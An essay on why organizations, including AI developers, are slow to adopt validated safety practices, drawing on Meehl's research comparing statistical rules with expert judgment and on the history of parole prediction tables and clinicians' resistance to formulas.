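# Why validated safety practices spread slowly inside organizations building AI

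## What a validated practice is, and what it means to adopt one

A safety practice is a routine that an organization follows so that its decisions or products do less harm. Hospitals, prisons, banks and technology companies all have them, and researchers have tested some carefully. Organizations have often failed to adopt practices that tested well. Over the twentieth century, researchers offered parole boards, clinicians and lenders simple statistical methods for predicting who would reoffend, recover or repay. These methods generally matched or beat the judgment of experienced professionals, but many of those professionals took decades to use them or never did. Staff at AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models, now similarly know of ways to test and oversee models but use them unevenly.

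Whether slow uptake is a failure depends first on how good the evidence for the practice was. A practice is validated when data from cases its designers did not work with show that it achieves its purpose. The cases must be new because a rule fitted to a set of records fits their chance features as well as their real patterns, and so will look good on those records whether or not it works elsewhere.

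### Meehl's question

Much of the research on validation comes from comparisons of two ways to predict what will happen to a person. Statistical prediction combines the facts about a case by a fixed rule derived from past outcomes. In its simplest form, a clerk looks up earlier prisoners with the same age, offense and record, finds that 30 percent of them violated parole, and uses 30 percent as the current prisoner's risk. In expert judgment, a person combines the facts in their head, without a fixed rule. Older writers call statistical prediction "actuarial" or "mechanical" and expert judgment "clinical", even when the expert is a banker or a dean. "Mechanical" is slightly broader, because it also covers fixed rules whose weights somebody chose by hand.

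The psychologist Paul Meehl compared statistical rules with expert judgment in his 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, restates the book's question in modern terms: does a statistical rule or an expert predict the future more accurately when both have the same fixed data and the decision has a small set of possible outcomes? Meehl had in mind yes-or-no questions, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend if released, and thought experts indispensable for open-ended ones. He also held the data constant, so his question covered how to combine facts and left out which facts to collect.

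A formal rule can use an expert's impressions as inputs, though people easily confuse the kind of data with the way of combining them. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe a 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Its 30 items came from social histories and psychiatric examinations, and some were as interpretive as whether a patient's character was "anal" or "oral". The weights came from judgment and earlier studies and were not fitted to the patients being assessed. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90 percent of the patients who went into remission and 85 percent of those who did not improve, compared with 52 and 49 percent for the psychiatric staff. The scale did better even though hospital staff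 rated the outcomes, which probably made the staff's own forecasts look more accurate.

### What the comparisons found

Researchers had published about 20 such comparisons by 1954, starting with the sociologist Ernest Burgess's parole tables of 1928. By Meehl's count, experts clearly did better in only one, and a later critic traced that result to a statistical error.

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, have since measured the pattern. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) covered 136 studies of health and human behavior and found the rules about 10 percent more accurate on average. According to Recht, the rule was clearly better in about 46 percent of cases, the expert was clearly better in 6 percent, and the two were level in 48 percent. "Clearly" means a gap at least as large as that between 50 and 60 percent of predictions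 correct. Depending on the method of analysis, Grove and colleagues found the rule clearly better in 33 to 47 percent of cases and the expert clearly better in 6 to 16 percent, so the figures people usually quote are near the end most favorable to rules. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues published the other meta-analysis in 2006. Recht reports that 52 percent of its 48 comparisons favored the statistical method, 10 percent favored the expert, and 38 percent showed similar performance.

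The design of the 136 studies makes the result stronger than the percentages alone suggest. Grove and Meehl explain that in most of the studies the experts had all the information the rule used and more, and that in none did the rule have more than the experts. In a 1943 study, for example, college counselors predicted freshmen's grades after interviewing them and seeing their personality and vocational-interest scores and an eight-page questionnaire. An equation that used only an aptitude score and the high school record predicted women's grades about as well as the counselors did, and men's grades better. Across the meta-analysis, experience and professional training made little difference to how well experts did against the rule. The eight studies that experts won had nothing obvious in common, which disappointed researchers who had hoped to find the areas where experts do best.

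Newer reviews from medicine are less favorable to rules. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) compared clinicians with models that forecast the course of an illness. The main measure was discrimination, the ability to assign higher risks to the patients who go on to have the outcome. Of 124 comparisons, 46.7 percent showed no significant difference, 25 percent favored the models and 28.2 percent favored the clinicians. The models did better on calibration (events given a 20 percent chance should happen about 20 percent of the time), but only four studies compared it. Nearly all the studies had a high risk of bias.

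*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) found 46 comparisons between diagnostic rules and clinicians, covering 13 conditions. Rules and clinicians missed a similar share of cases in 36 comparisons, though in nine of those the rule raised fewer false alarms. The rule missed more cases in eight comparisons, and in the other two it missed fewer but raised more false alarms. The reviewers attribute most of the differences to the thresholds that rules and clinicians used for diagnosing a condition.

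In criminal justice, recent evidence supports the same conclusion as older evidence. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues had found earlier reviews shaky because two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or before and 89 percent had serious methodological limitations. But *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, a meta-analysis of 31 direct comparisons with 45,673 risk judgments, still found that risk assessment tools predicted violent offending, and offending in general, significantly better than unstructured judgment did.

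All this supports a presumption in favor of rules, stronger in some fields than in others, but it does not validate any particular rule. A hospital still has to find out whether a given rule works for its own patients.

### The broken leg and the arithmetic of overrides

Experts often reply that they notice things no table contains. Meehl took this objection seriously and gave the best-known example of it. Suppose a rule gives a professor an 84 percent chance of going to the movies on Friday night, and the forecaster then learns that the professor has a fractured femur and is in a hip cast. The forecaster should clearly override the rule, meaning depart from what it indicates. Grove and Meehl argue that the example is persuasive because anyone can verify the fracture and everyone agrees on what follows from it, and that parole hearings and therapy sessions usually lack both features. For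 example, people can dispute both a parole board member's sense that a prisoner has matured and what follows from it.

When a rule predicts one of two outcomes, overriding it improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. Suppose 30 percent of 1,000 prisoners will fail on parole, and the rule predicts success for all of them. It is right 700 times. An expert then overrides it in 100 cases and predicts failure. Each correct override turns a wrong prediction into a right one, and each mistaken override does the reverse. If 60 of the overrides are right, the number of correct predictions rises to 720. An expert who picked names at random would be right about 30 times and lower the total to about 660. An expert who is right 45 times has real insight, because he identifies failures 50 percent more often than chance would, but he still lowers the total to 690.

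The threshold of one half assumes that both kinds of error do equal harm. If an unforeseen failure does twice as much harm as a needless refusal, overrides do more good than harm once more than a third of them are right, and the expert who is right in 45 out of 100 meets that standard. The diagnostic studies suggest that some disputes that seem to be about accuracy are really about how much harm each kind of error does.

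Grove and Meehl used the same counting to work from overall scores back to how often experts' departures from the rule are right. Where expert and rule agree, they score the same. If experts' departures were right more often than not, experts would score higher overall, and in the comparisons they generally do not. Their departures must therefore tend to be wrong. Grove and Meehl acknowledge a weakness in this argument. Many departures come from inconsistency in weighing ordinary facts rather than from deliberate overrides, and these could outweigh a smaller number of genuine "broken legs", unusual facts that justify overriding the rule, that experts call correctly. In 1996 they knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of departure, and they advised experts to set a high threshold for overriding.

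An organization does not have to choose between human judgment and a decision rule. People may know things that aren't in the recorded data, so *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) frames the practical question as whether human judgment can improve the best rule the organization could feasibly use.

### Did the scoring decide the contest?

Recht accepts the findings but argues that the scoring method nearly guaranteed them. Under Meehl's terms, everyone in a group with identical recorded data must receive the same prediction, p. If a share q of the group turns out to have the outcome, the group's average score depends only on p, q and the scoring formula.

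The Brier score, a common formula, penalizes a forecast by the squared distance between it and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. For an event with frequency q and a forecast p, the average penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. For the prisoners above, with q at 0.3, the average penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 0.3 and 0.30 for a forecast of 0. If the score instead counts correct yes-or-no predictions, the best choice is to predict the more common outcome. Under either score, the best prediction is a function of frequencies, so it is a statistical rule. Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" to mean that the choice of measure determines the best procedure.

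The algebra is correct and helps to explain why the results are so uniform, but it shows only that an ideal rule wins, one built from the rates in the same cases used to score it. Real rules are built from older cases. The derivation doesn't guarantee that the 1941 scale, with its hand-set weights, would beat a hospital's psychiatrists; researchers had to discover that it did. A real rule can also be poor because it uses too few or too many variables, or because the population it was based on has since changed. Recht notes that some medical risk scores stay fixed for decades although they lose their value within years.

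The objection is stronger against the claim that a better average means a better decision. A judge or a family doctor may weigh benefits that the score omits, and the person being judged or treated cares more about their own case than about the average. Where an organization's goal is itself an average, such as fewer loan defaults or fewer unnecessary hospital admissions, the evidence for rules still holds. Meehl's reply to experts who insist that a case is different also holds. He proposed keeping a record of how often such claims prove right.

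### From an accurate tool to a practice in use

A tool needs more than accuracy to be worth having. In *Applying the Acute Ischemic Heart Disease Predictive Instrument*, a trial of a cardiac tool in a community hospital, Corey and Merenstein (1987) proposed testing any new predictive instrument for accuracy, usefulness and acceptability. Accuracy is how well the instrument estimates risk. Usefulness is how well that estimate improves the decision-maker's conclusions, so an accurate tool is not useful if it only confirms what people already knew. Acceptability is whether the staff who use it see it as worthwhile. Corey and Merenstein observed that most published studies had looked only at accuracy, and they knew of none that had assessed acceptability.

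Many safety practices have not passed even a test of accuracy or usefulness. An endorsed practice is one that experts recommend although nobody has measured its effect on outcomes. It may well be good, but an organization that declines it is rejecting advice rather than ignoring data, and a fair account of the delay should include that distinction.

Adopting a practice means regularly using it in real decisions. An organization that buys a tool or announces a policy but decides much as before has adopted it only on paper. The difference is hard to see in the records, because when a rule and an expert agree, the decision matches the rule whether or not anybody consulted it. Only cases where they disagree can show whether the rule is being used. Grove and Meehl made a similar point to clinicians who said they used both equations and clinical judgment. When an equation favors a dental school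 applicant and the dean's committee does not, the school cannot both admit and reject the applicant.

There may also be no sound practice to adopt yet. This is a knowledge gap, whereas in an adoption gap a sound practice exists but people don't use it. Clinicians who objected that they had no formula for their patients were claiming a knowledge gap, and Grove and Meehl granted that nobody can use what they do not have. They added that a clinic could often close the gap cheaply by having a clerk tally predictions against outcomes over a few hundred cases. Incentives or a legal requirement may close an adoption gap, but where nobody knows what works, they are likely to produce only nominal adoption.

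AI developers face each of these problems in a harder form. Their safety tools include evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and safety frameworks, which are published policies on which test results trigger which safeguards. A parole board can count violations within a few years, but a developer trying to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened has no comparable outcomes to count. A practice meant to prevent such a catastrophe can therefore be widely endorsed without being validated, and a company's reluctance to adopt it may reflect reasonable doubt as well as neglect. For a published framework, the informative cases are again the disagreements, here between a test result that calls for delay and the launch schedule.

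## Parole boards and prediction tables, from 1928 to the 1970s and after

Parole is the conditional release of a prisoner before the sentence ends. In the 1920s, American parole boards had wide latitude over when to grant it, so in practice they decided how long many people stayed in prison. In Illinois, this power led to a scandal in 1926. Stevenson and Cox (2026), in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, recount that prisoners killed a deputy warden during an escape, and that police searching the office then found letters showing that he and other officials had been selling parole for cash and political favors. As calls to reform or abolish parole grew, the governor appointed a commission of independent experts. One was Ernest Burgess, the University of Chicago sociologist, who produced his prediction table for the commission's report.

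### How Burgess's table worked

Burgess took the records of 3,000 parolees, 1,000 from each of three Illinois prisons. *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) describes how he scored them. He first sorted the men by whether they had violated parole and by 21 items in their files, such as type of offense, number of associates and nationality. Each item divided the men into subgroups. Men in subgroups with a lower violation rate than parolees as a whole received one point for that item, and the others received none. Each man's score was his total points, from 0 to 21. Burgess then grouped the scores and used each group's violation rate as the forecast for new applicants with similar scores.

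The published table covers 1,000 of the men:

| Points | Men | Violated parole |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1.5% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 2.2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 106 | 15.1% |
| 11 | 110 | 22.7% |
| 10 | 88 | 34.1% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 43.9% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 67.1% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 76.0% |

Critics soon objected that the method weighted every item equally, although some items predicted parole violations much better than others. But when the sociologist George Vold scored 1,192 Minnesota cases with and without weights, the two sets of scores ranked the men in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.92).

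Burgess also had forecasts from prison psychiatrists. Grove and Meehl report that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the table at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure, and that they left a sizable share of cases undecided. Burgess tested the table on the same men whose records he had used to build it, which gave it some advantage. The advantage was probably small, because he had so many cases and fitted no weights, but the table was not yet a validated practice.

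Illinois introduced the method in 1933. It employed actuaries in its prisons to do the scoring, many of them Burgess's current or former students.

### Why other states held back

Twenty years later no other state had followed, partly because the tables did not seem to help much. In 1949 the sociologists Lloyd Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan proposed measuring how much a table reduced the number of wrong forecasts, compared with simply predicting the more common outcome for everyone. For 22 published tables, the average reduction was only 16 percent.

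Of the 1,000 men in Burgess's table, 285 violated parole, so a board that predicted success for all of them would have been wrong 285 times. The table would change that prediction only for groups in which more than half the men violated parole, which were the 110 men with six points or fewer. Of these, 76 violated and 34 did not, so predicting failure for all 110 would correct 76 errors and add 34 new ones, leaving 243 errors, about 15 percent fewer.

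This test undervalues the tables, however, because it doesn't count the distinction between the 208 men with at least 14 points, only four of whom violated parole, and the 287 men with seven to nine points, of whom 126 did. That difference helps a board decide whom to release first or how long to wait. But a board member who saw parole as a yes-or-no decision could fairly conclude that a table would rarely change that decision.

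The tables also became less accurate when applied to later parolees. In the 1930s Barkev Sanders built one from 5,683 federal prisoners and tested it on 2,838 men paroled in the following six months. The violation rates no longer rose steadily as scores fell, and the new pattern may have been due to chance. Illinois adopted a larger table in 1938. Michael Hakeem checked it against 1,108 men paroled in 1939 and 1940 and found violation rates about 13 percent lower, on average, than it predicted. Ohlin confirmed the problem using data on 8,013 parolees from 1936 to 1944. A board that relied on the 1938 table would have overestimated the risk of applicants at every level of the scale.

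Ohlin showed that 12 items predicted as well as Burgess's 21. He also found a steady relation between the number of men who violated in their first year of parole and the number who would violate over the full five years, so an actuary could update the table annually instead of waiting five years. But annual updating takes staff and good records, and a state that copied the Illinois table without employing actuaries as Illinois did would have ended up with an outdated one.

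These were good reasons to doubt any particular table, but they did not show that unaided judgment was better. In one small comparison that Schuessler reports, the Illinois actuary Ferris Laune asked several inmates in 1934 to guess how 150 men they knew would do on parole. By 1950 researchers could check the guesses for 110 of the men. The guesses did slightly worse than Burgess's method, and neither did much better than assuming the average rate for everyone. Schuessler's review cites no similar check on the forecasts of parole boards themselves. A 1923 study of the Massachusetts board by the law professor S. B. Warner gave some reason to doubt those forecasts, because it found little or no basis for many of the board's assumptions. For example, the board counted a sexual offense against an applicant, though sexual offenders succeeded on parole more often than most other groups.

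In 1954, Schuessler found that Illinois was still the only state that collected actuarial data and used it continuously to select people for parole. He attributed this to "political, legal, economic, and ideological" circumstances but did not elaborate. He also noted that the tables had not greatly reduced uncertainty about how an individual would behave. He thought the method was sound, but that the available items did not separate violators from other parolees sharply enough and that social changes could quickly alter violation rates.

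Gottfredson, Wilkins and colleagues gave two further reasons in a 1974 report, *The Utilization of Experience in Parole Decision-Making*. One was that people had doubted the ethics of using group statistics to decide about individuals more than the accuracy of the statistics. The other was that the tables helped with only one of a board's questions, since boards also had to consider whether a prisoner had been punished enough and whether the procedure was fair. A survey for the project asked 57 state and 12 federal board representatives to rate 101 factors in parole decisions. Statistical prediction ranked 70th among the state representatives and 68th among the federal ones, even though both groups put protecting the public, and releasing people when they were most likely to succeed, among their three most important goals.

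On this evidence, the delay was largely reasonable until the 1950s because the tables were only modestly informative and few researchers had tested them on new cases. The delay in the 1960s is harder to defend, because by then California had prediction formulas that had remained accurate over several years of new cases, and boards elsewhere could have tested them on their own records with little effort.

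### A board that helped to design its own table

The United States Board of Parole, which decided when federal prisoners were released, eventually ran such a test. According to the United States Parole Commission's *History of the Federal Parole System* (2003), the board itself asked in 1969 for a large study of its decisions and received a federal grant for it. Don Gottfredson and Leslie Wilkins directed the study, and the research center of the National Council on Crime and Delinquency administered it.

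The researchers first offered the board one of the California formulas, which predicted outcomes for federal prisoners about as well as for Californians. Board members rejected it because they were reluctant to rely on only seven factors, and because all seven were fixed on the day a prisoner arrived, so the formula ignored conduct in prison and plans for release. The technical answer to the first objection was that the formula left out many other predictive factors only because they overlapped with the seven it used. The researchers nevertheless built a new table with 20 equally weighted items, including custody level, punishments in prison and living arrangements after release. The board reacted favorably and agreed to try the table, although the researchers had not yet validated it because they had used all 315 cases in their small samples to choose the items.

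From November 1971 to June 1972, the researchers ran an experiment on live cases, assigning them to four groups by digits in the prisoners' identification numbers. In the first group, the file contained the table's estimate of the applicant's chances, and board members also wrote down their own. In the second, members wrote down an estimate without seeing the table's. In the third, they saw the table's estimate but were not asked to write down their own. The board decided cases in the fourth group in the usual way.

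Seeing the table brought members' estimates closer to it, raising the correlation between the two from 0.53 to 0.74. It also brought their decisions closer to the scores. Under the usual procedure, applicants with better scores were held for fewer extra months, but the correlation was only −0.18. It strengthened to between −0.30 and −0.35 with the table in the file, and to −0.29 when members merely wrote down their own estimates. Much of the effect on decisions may therefore have come from making members think about risk.

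The experiment also shows that an accurate prediction can have a limited effect. On average, members gave applicants about a 60 percent chance of success, while the table gave them about 70 percent. Seeing the table did not make members more optimistic or reduce the share of split votes. Average waits were longer in all three experimental groups than under the usual procedure, even though the table was generally more favorable to applicants. Members now had an estimate of risk but no agreed policy on how many months a given level of risk should add.

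### The Salient Factor Score

The board filled that gap with a grid, which it began piloting at five prisons in October 1972 and extended to all federal parole decisions at the end of 1973. One side of the grid listed six categories of offense severity, and the other listed four categories for the applicant's prospects on parole. Each cell gave the range of months that a prisoner with a good prison record would usually serve before release.

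The board estimated an applicant's prospects with a short checklist called the Salient Factor Score. In *Parole Decision-Making*, Hoffman and Beck (1974) explain how they built the version used from November 1973. They started with 66 variables on 902 people who left federal prisons in early 1970, and kept nine of the variables. They chose simple addition over more elaborate statistics because earlier studies had found that complex formulas lost more of their accuracy on new cases, and because hearing examiners would make fewer mistakes with a simple sum. They also left out some items that predicted outcomes, such as arrests that had not led to conviction, because they thought it unethical to hold these against an applicant.

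The table below scores an invented applicant who is in prison for forging $5,000 worth of checks.

| Item | Points available | Applicant | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior convictions | 2 for none, 1 for one or two, 0 for more | Two | 1 |
| Prior incarcerations | 2 for none, 1 for one or two, 0 for more | One | 1 |
| Age when first committed | 1 if 18 or older | 20 | 1 |
| Current offense | 1 if it did not involve auto theft | Forgery | 1 |
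| Record on parole | 1 if no revocation or new commitment | One revocation | 0 |
| Drug history | 1 if no heroin, cocaine or barbiturate dependence | None | 1 |
| Education | 1 if finished 12th grade or an equivalent | Left in 10th grade | 0 |
| Work or full-time school | 1 if at least 6 of the last 24 months in the community | 8 months | 1 |
| Release plan | 1 if living with spouse or children | Living with a brother | 0 |
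| **Total** | **11** | | **6** |

Six points put this man in the "good" category, and the board rated a forgery of this size as moderate in severity. *Federal Parole Guidelines* (Hoffman, 1975) gives a range of 16 to 20 months for that combination. With a score of nine or more, the range would have been 12 to 16 months.

Hoffman and Beck tested the score on 1,581 other people released in 1970. They counted an outcome as favorable if, for two years, the person received no new sentence of 60 days or more, did not return to prison for a parole violation and had no outstanding warrant for absconding.

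| Category | Score | Favorable outcome, original 902 cases | Favorable outcome, 1,581 new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 9–11 | 93.0% | 91.2% |
| Good | 6–8 | 77.4% | 79.1% |
| Fair | 4–5 | 60.8% | 68.4% |
| Poor | 0–3 | 49.8% | 55.4% |

The score therefore met the standard for a validated practice as a measure of risk, though it was not especially accurate. Its correlation with outcomes in the new cases was 0.28, where perfect prediction would have given about 0.75. An earlier California formula had reached 0.26, and Hoffman and Beck describe similar results for other tools, going back to Ohlin's in 1951. The four categories would have been worthless by Ohlin and Duncan's test, because most people in every category succeeded and the best yes-or-no forecast was therefore success for everyone. The categories became useful because the board now treated parole mainly as a question of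 when to release someone, and the difference between a 55 and a 91 percent success rate mattered to that decision.

The grid was also easier to accept because it was a consistent version of the board's own policy, which members could later change. The researchers had found that they could predict members' decisions fairly well from how members rated the severity of the offense and the chances of success. They then analyzed the board's decisions from the previous two years and used them as the starting point for the grid's ranges. In a January 1973 speech, the board's chairman, Maurice Sigler, said that boards did not know how much weight they gave to different factors, and that they could not argue properly about the weights until these were made explicit.

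### Overrides and written reasons

Hearing examiners could depart from the guidelines in two ways. If they thought the Salient Factor Score misjudged an applicant's risk, they could substitute their own estimate, provided they explained why in writing. They could also accept the score but choose a release date outside the range, if they stated their reasons and, under the procedure Hoffman and Beck describe, got an additional examiner's approval. The procedure now formally allowed examiners to act on the objection that every case is different, but doing so took a little extra work.

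Applicants also saw the reasoning. Anyone denied parole received a written notice within 15 working days, with the severity rating, the points for each item and the guideline range. Hoffman describes a man who had stolen several cars and whose range was 26 to 32 months. The examiners held him longer because he had been part of a large criminal conspiracy and had two recent, serious disciplinary infractions. Both were claims he could check and dispute.

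In the first half of 1975 the board held 5,993 initial hearings, and 16.2 percent of the decisions fell outside the guidelines, with 8.7 percent below the range and 7.5 percent above it. The real rate of agreement was somewhat lower, because the board counted a decision as inside the guidelines whenever the prisoner's sentence left it no choice. And since the ranges came from past decisions, many decisions would have fallen inside them even without the guidelines. But examiners had to calculate a score and look up a range at every initial hearing, so the guidelines were part of how the board worked in practice.

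The board had created the records that Meehl wanted, with a written reason for each override. But Hoffman does not report how the people released under overrides fared, so these figures cannot show whether overrides improved the board's predictions. Many overrides had nothing to do with prediction, such as when examiners shortened terms because of serious medical problems or lengthened them for unusually grave offenses.

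### What pressure the board was under

Gottfredson and colleagues describe "unprecedented criticism" of the board during the three years of the study. Newspapers, magazines and members of Congress accused it of secrecy, arbitrariness, giving in to pressure from the executive branch and failing to explain its refusals. In 1972 Representative Kastenmeier and Senator Burdick each introduced a bill to reform parole procedures. Courts had started to require boards to state their reasons. In *Morrissey v. Brewer* (1972) the Supreme Court set out the procedures that boards must follow before revoking parole, but the ruling did not cover decisions to grant or refuse it.

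The timing suggests that pressure sped up adoption more than it started the work. The board had asked for its study in 1969, while the articles and bills that Gottfredson and colleagues cite date from 1971 and 1972. The board put the guidelines into use at the height of the criticism, and they answered the main complaints directly. The board also had a practical motive, because it wanted to split its work among five regional offices and let hearing examiners make most decisions, and it could hardly delegate a policy that existed only in its members' heads. A larger budget also helped. It rose from about $1.4 million in fiscal year 1973 to just over $2 million in 1974, partly to pay for the reorganization, and the board now had its own research unit.

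Nearly all of this history comes from people who built the system or from the agency that ran it, and they had reason to present it as a success. The legal record gives their account some independent support. The guidelines survived several court challenges, and one federal court praised the written notices as objective and informative. In 1976 Congress required explicit guidelines and written reasons for denial, and renamed the board the United States Parole Commission.

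### How the method spread

Seventeen state parole systems joined the project as observers in its first year, and 48 agencies sent people to a 1973 meeting in New Orleans, where the researchers presented their results and explained the guidelines with a 23-minute film. California's parole board adopted a similar system in March 1975. Later that year, another federally funded project was studying whether guidelines would suit other states. According to the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt, whom Stevenson and Cox cite, Illinois was the only state to use a parole prediction tool until the 1960s. Stevenson and Cox report that many states now use risk scores in bail, sentencing and parole decisions.

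The United States Parole Commission kept revising the federal score, and by 1981 had cut it from seven items to six. The shorter version predicted as well as the old one and was expected to be easier to score reliably. In 1984 Congress abolished parole for future federal offenders and told a new commission to write sentencing guidelines for judges, which applied to offenses committed from November 1987. The Parole Commission says that Congress made this choice largely because the parole guidelines had worked. If so, their success in structuring parole decisions helped persuade Congress to use guidelines for sentencing instead.

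### Race, eugenics and fairness

Harcourt's book *Against Prediction* (2006) argues that prediction tools in criminal justice entrench inequality and may not make the public safer. The early tables clearly support the first claim. Burgess's factors included race or nationality, "mental age", and "social type", which had categories such as hobo and ne'er-do-well. They also included the applicant's neighborhood, and Burgess's private notes show that two of the neighborhood categories were explicitly Black. Clark Tibbitts, Burgess's former research assistant, built a table for another Illinois prison that penalized applicants for being Black and for coming from or returning to a Black community. The method produced such penalties almost automatically, because any group with an above-average violation rate lost a point, even if the cause was closer policing or a lack of jobs.

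Stevenson and Cox trace the tables to eugenic criminology, which held that most crime comes from people with inborn defects and that the state should confine them indefinitely, partly to stop them from having children. Burgess belonged to the American Eugenics Society and served on the board of its journal. A textbook he co-wrote reprinted a passage recommending that "defectives" be segregated during their reproductive years. Stevenson and Cox also point out that almost every item in his table was settled by the time of sentencing, and only the record of punishments in prison could reflect any change in the person. They conclude that the score ranked people by a supposedly fixed tendency to commit crime.

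The evidence about Burgess's beliefs is strong, but the evidence that they shaped his table is less direct. Most of his research dealt with the social causes of crime, and Stevenson and Cox acknowledge that he wrote little about biological ones. The historian Morgan Shahan reads him as rejecting the idea of a born criminal. A simpler explanation for the table's use of items fixed before the sentence began is that early researchers used whatever the prison files contained. The criticism of the design still applies, whatever Burgess intended. Federal board members made much the same complaint about the California formula in 1971. The Salient Factor Score only partly addressed it, since most of its nine items were also fixed before the sentence began, and the board considered conduct in prison separately.

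Stevenson and Cox themselves say that tainted origins do not automatically discredit the tools used today, and that these tools are not necessarily worse than judges' intuitions. Outsiders can also see an objectionable item in a published score and demand its removal, which they cannot do with a judge's intuition. Race was not among the nine items in the federal score. Gottfredson and colleagues were too optimistic in thinking that a board which weighed risk, severity and conduct, and ignored race, was unlikely to face accusations of racial bias. If police make more arrests in one neighborhood, its residents will collect more convictions, and a score based on convictions will rate them as riskier. Hoffman and Beck did not report results by race, so we cannot tell from their validation figures how large this effect was.

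Another objection, which would apply even to a perfectly unbiased score, is that using risk to decide on release keeps some people in prison for crimes they have not committed. Under the 1975 guidelines, a robber with a very good score could expect to serve 26 to 36 months, while one with a poor score could expect 55 to 65. The second robber served about two years longer because of what people like him had done after release, although 55 percent of those in the poor category had stayed out of serious trouble. A more accurate score would reduce the number of people held unnecessarily, but the objection would remain. It applies equally to a board that estimates risk by intuition, so a board could consistently have refused the tables on this ground only if it had also stopped making its own guesses about who would reoffend.

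## Psychologists and emergency physicians who declined to use formulas

The federal parole board adopted its guidelines as a body, and its examiners then had to apply them at every hearing. Psychologists and physicians mostly choose for themselves how to combine the facts about a patient, so each has to be persuaded to use a formula. Many have refused, and they have recorded their reasons more fully than parole boards did.

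### How many psychologists used formulas

No one counted how many clinical psychologists followed the advice in Meehl's book until 55 years after it was published. *Survey on the Use of Clinical and Mechanical Prediction Methods* (Vrieze and Grove, 2009) reports replies from 183 of the 491 members of the American Psychological Association's clinical division who were surveyed. Of the 183, 98 percent made predictions by judgment and 31 percent used a mechanical method. Almost all those who used a mechanical method must also have used judgment, and the survey does not show which they followed when the two disagreed, so actual adoption may have been well below 31 percent.

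The most common reason psychologists gave for not using formulas was that the method is "conceptually misguided". Those who gave this reason were not saying that they knew too little about formulas, and a better formula would probably not have persuaded them.

Vrieze and Grove also found that how much respondents had discussed mechanical prediction in graduate school accounted for nearly all the other relationships in their data. But when they tried to model who uses formulas, no predictor was strong enough to hold up on new cases. The link with training is therefore tentative, and 63 percent of the psychologists surveyed did not reply.

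### The objections and how well the replies work

Grove and Meehl had listed 17 objections they often heard from clinicians and replied to each. Several are objections of principle, like the one that ranked first in the survey.

One objection to formulas is that statistics describe groups, while a clinician treats a unique person. Grove and Meehl ask the reader to imagine a patient who is considering a risky operation and wants to know how often it works and how many people die. Few patients would be satisfied if the doctor answered that they were unique and that percentages did not apply to them. The percentages matter even though the patient will have the operation only once, just as a prisoner forced to play a single round of Russian roulette would choose a revolver with one bullet over one with five.

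The objection does raise a real difficulty, because everyone belongs to many groups with different rates. Meehl used himself as an example. An actuary could start with the death rate for white men of 75, raise it for his damaged heart valve, and lower it because he walked five miles a day and had given up smoking. Each rate is correct for its group, but the groups shrink quickly as facts are added. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 subgroups, most of which will contain too few people to yield a stable rate. Formulas therefore need to be built carefully, but the difficulty is a poor reason to prefer judgment, because a clinician who relies on experience also has to decide which earlier patients the new one resembles.

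Other clinicians objected that a formula treats the patient as an object. Grove and Meehl answered that caring about people means wanting what is good for them, so a clinician who chooses the less accurate method because it feels warmer is putting their own feelings ahead of the patient's interests. This argument is convincing when the prediction serves the patient, but less so when it serves somebody else, such as a court deciding whether to detain the patient.

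Therapists also said that they wanted to change behavior, not predict it. Proponents of formulas replied that choosing a treatment already involves predicting that the patient will do better with it than without it. That is true, but a therapist could agree and still find most of the available formulas of little use, because they identify which patients will do badly, not which treatment would help them.

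Some clinicians accepted the research but thought they were better than the clinicians in the studies. Grove and Meehl replied that if only one or two clinicians in a hundred beat the formula, anyone who claims to be among them needs a track record to prove it. Others argued that clinicians would beat formulas if they learned from their mistakes. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg had tested this in 1965 by giving judges immediate feedback over 861 trials, and they still did not come close to the accuracy of an equation that gave four variables equal weight.

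Goldberg later found a likely reason why people predict less accurately than formulas. Twenty-nine clinicians had rated personality-test profiles as showing psychosis or neurosis, and he built an equation to imitate each clinician's ratings. Every equation predicted the patients' actual diagnoses better than the clinician it imitated. The equations contained no knowledge that the clinicians lacked, but they applied each clinician's own weights more consistently than the clinician did. The advantage was small, but 15 studies on various tasks have reproduced it.

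Grove and Meehl had a weaker answer to clinicians who objected that a formula from elsewhere might not suit their own patients, or might go out of date. They replied that clinicians' habits also come from other places and earlier times, and that a formula with a large advantage is unlikely to lose all of it in a new clinic. This is a reasonable presumption, but they admitted that they knew of no general evidence on how fast formulas lose accuracy, and the Illinois parole tables had become inaccurate within a few years.

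They also conceded that using a formula was not always cheaper than relying on a clinician. Meehl had estimated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But a commercial computer report on a personality test cost about $30, as much as an hour of a clinician's time, and most clinicians read the same test in 10 to 40 minutes.

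After answering the objections, Grove and Meehl suggested why clinicians resisted formulas. They thought clinicians feared for their jobs and self-image, were attached to their theories, and disliked the idea of a machine outperforming a person. They considered poor scientific education the biggest factor, since many clinicians did not know that anyone had made the comparisons. The survey's result on graduate school fits this account, which was mostly conjecture in 1996.

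### Experiments on algorithm aversion

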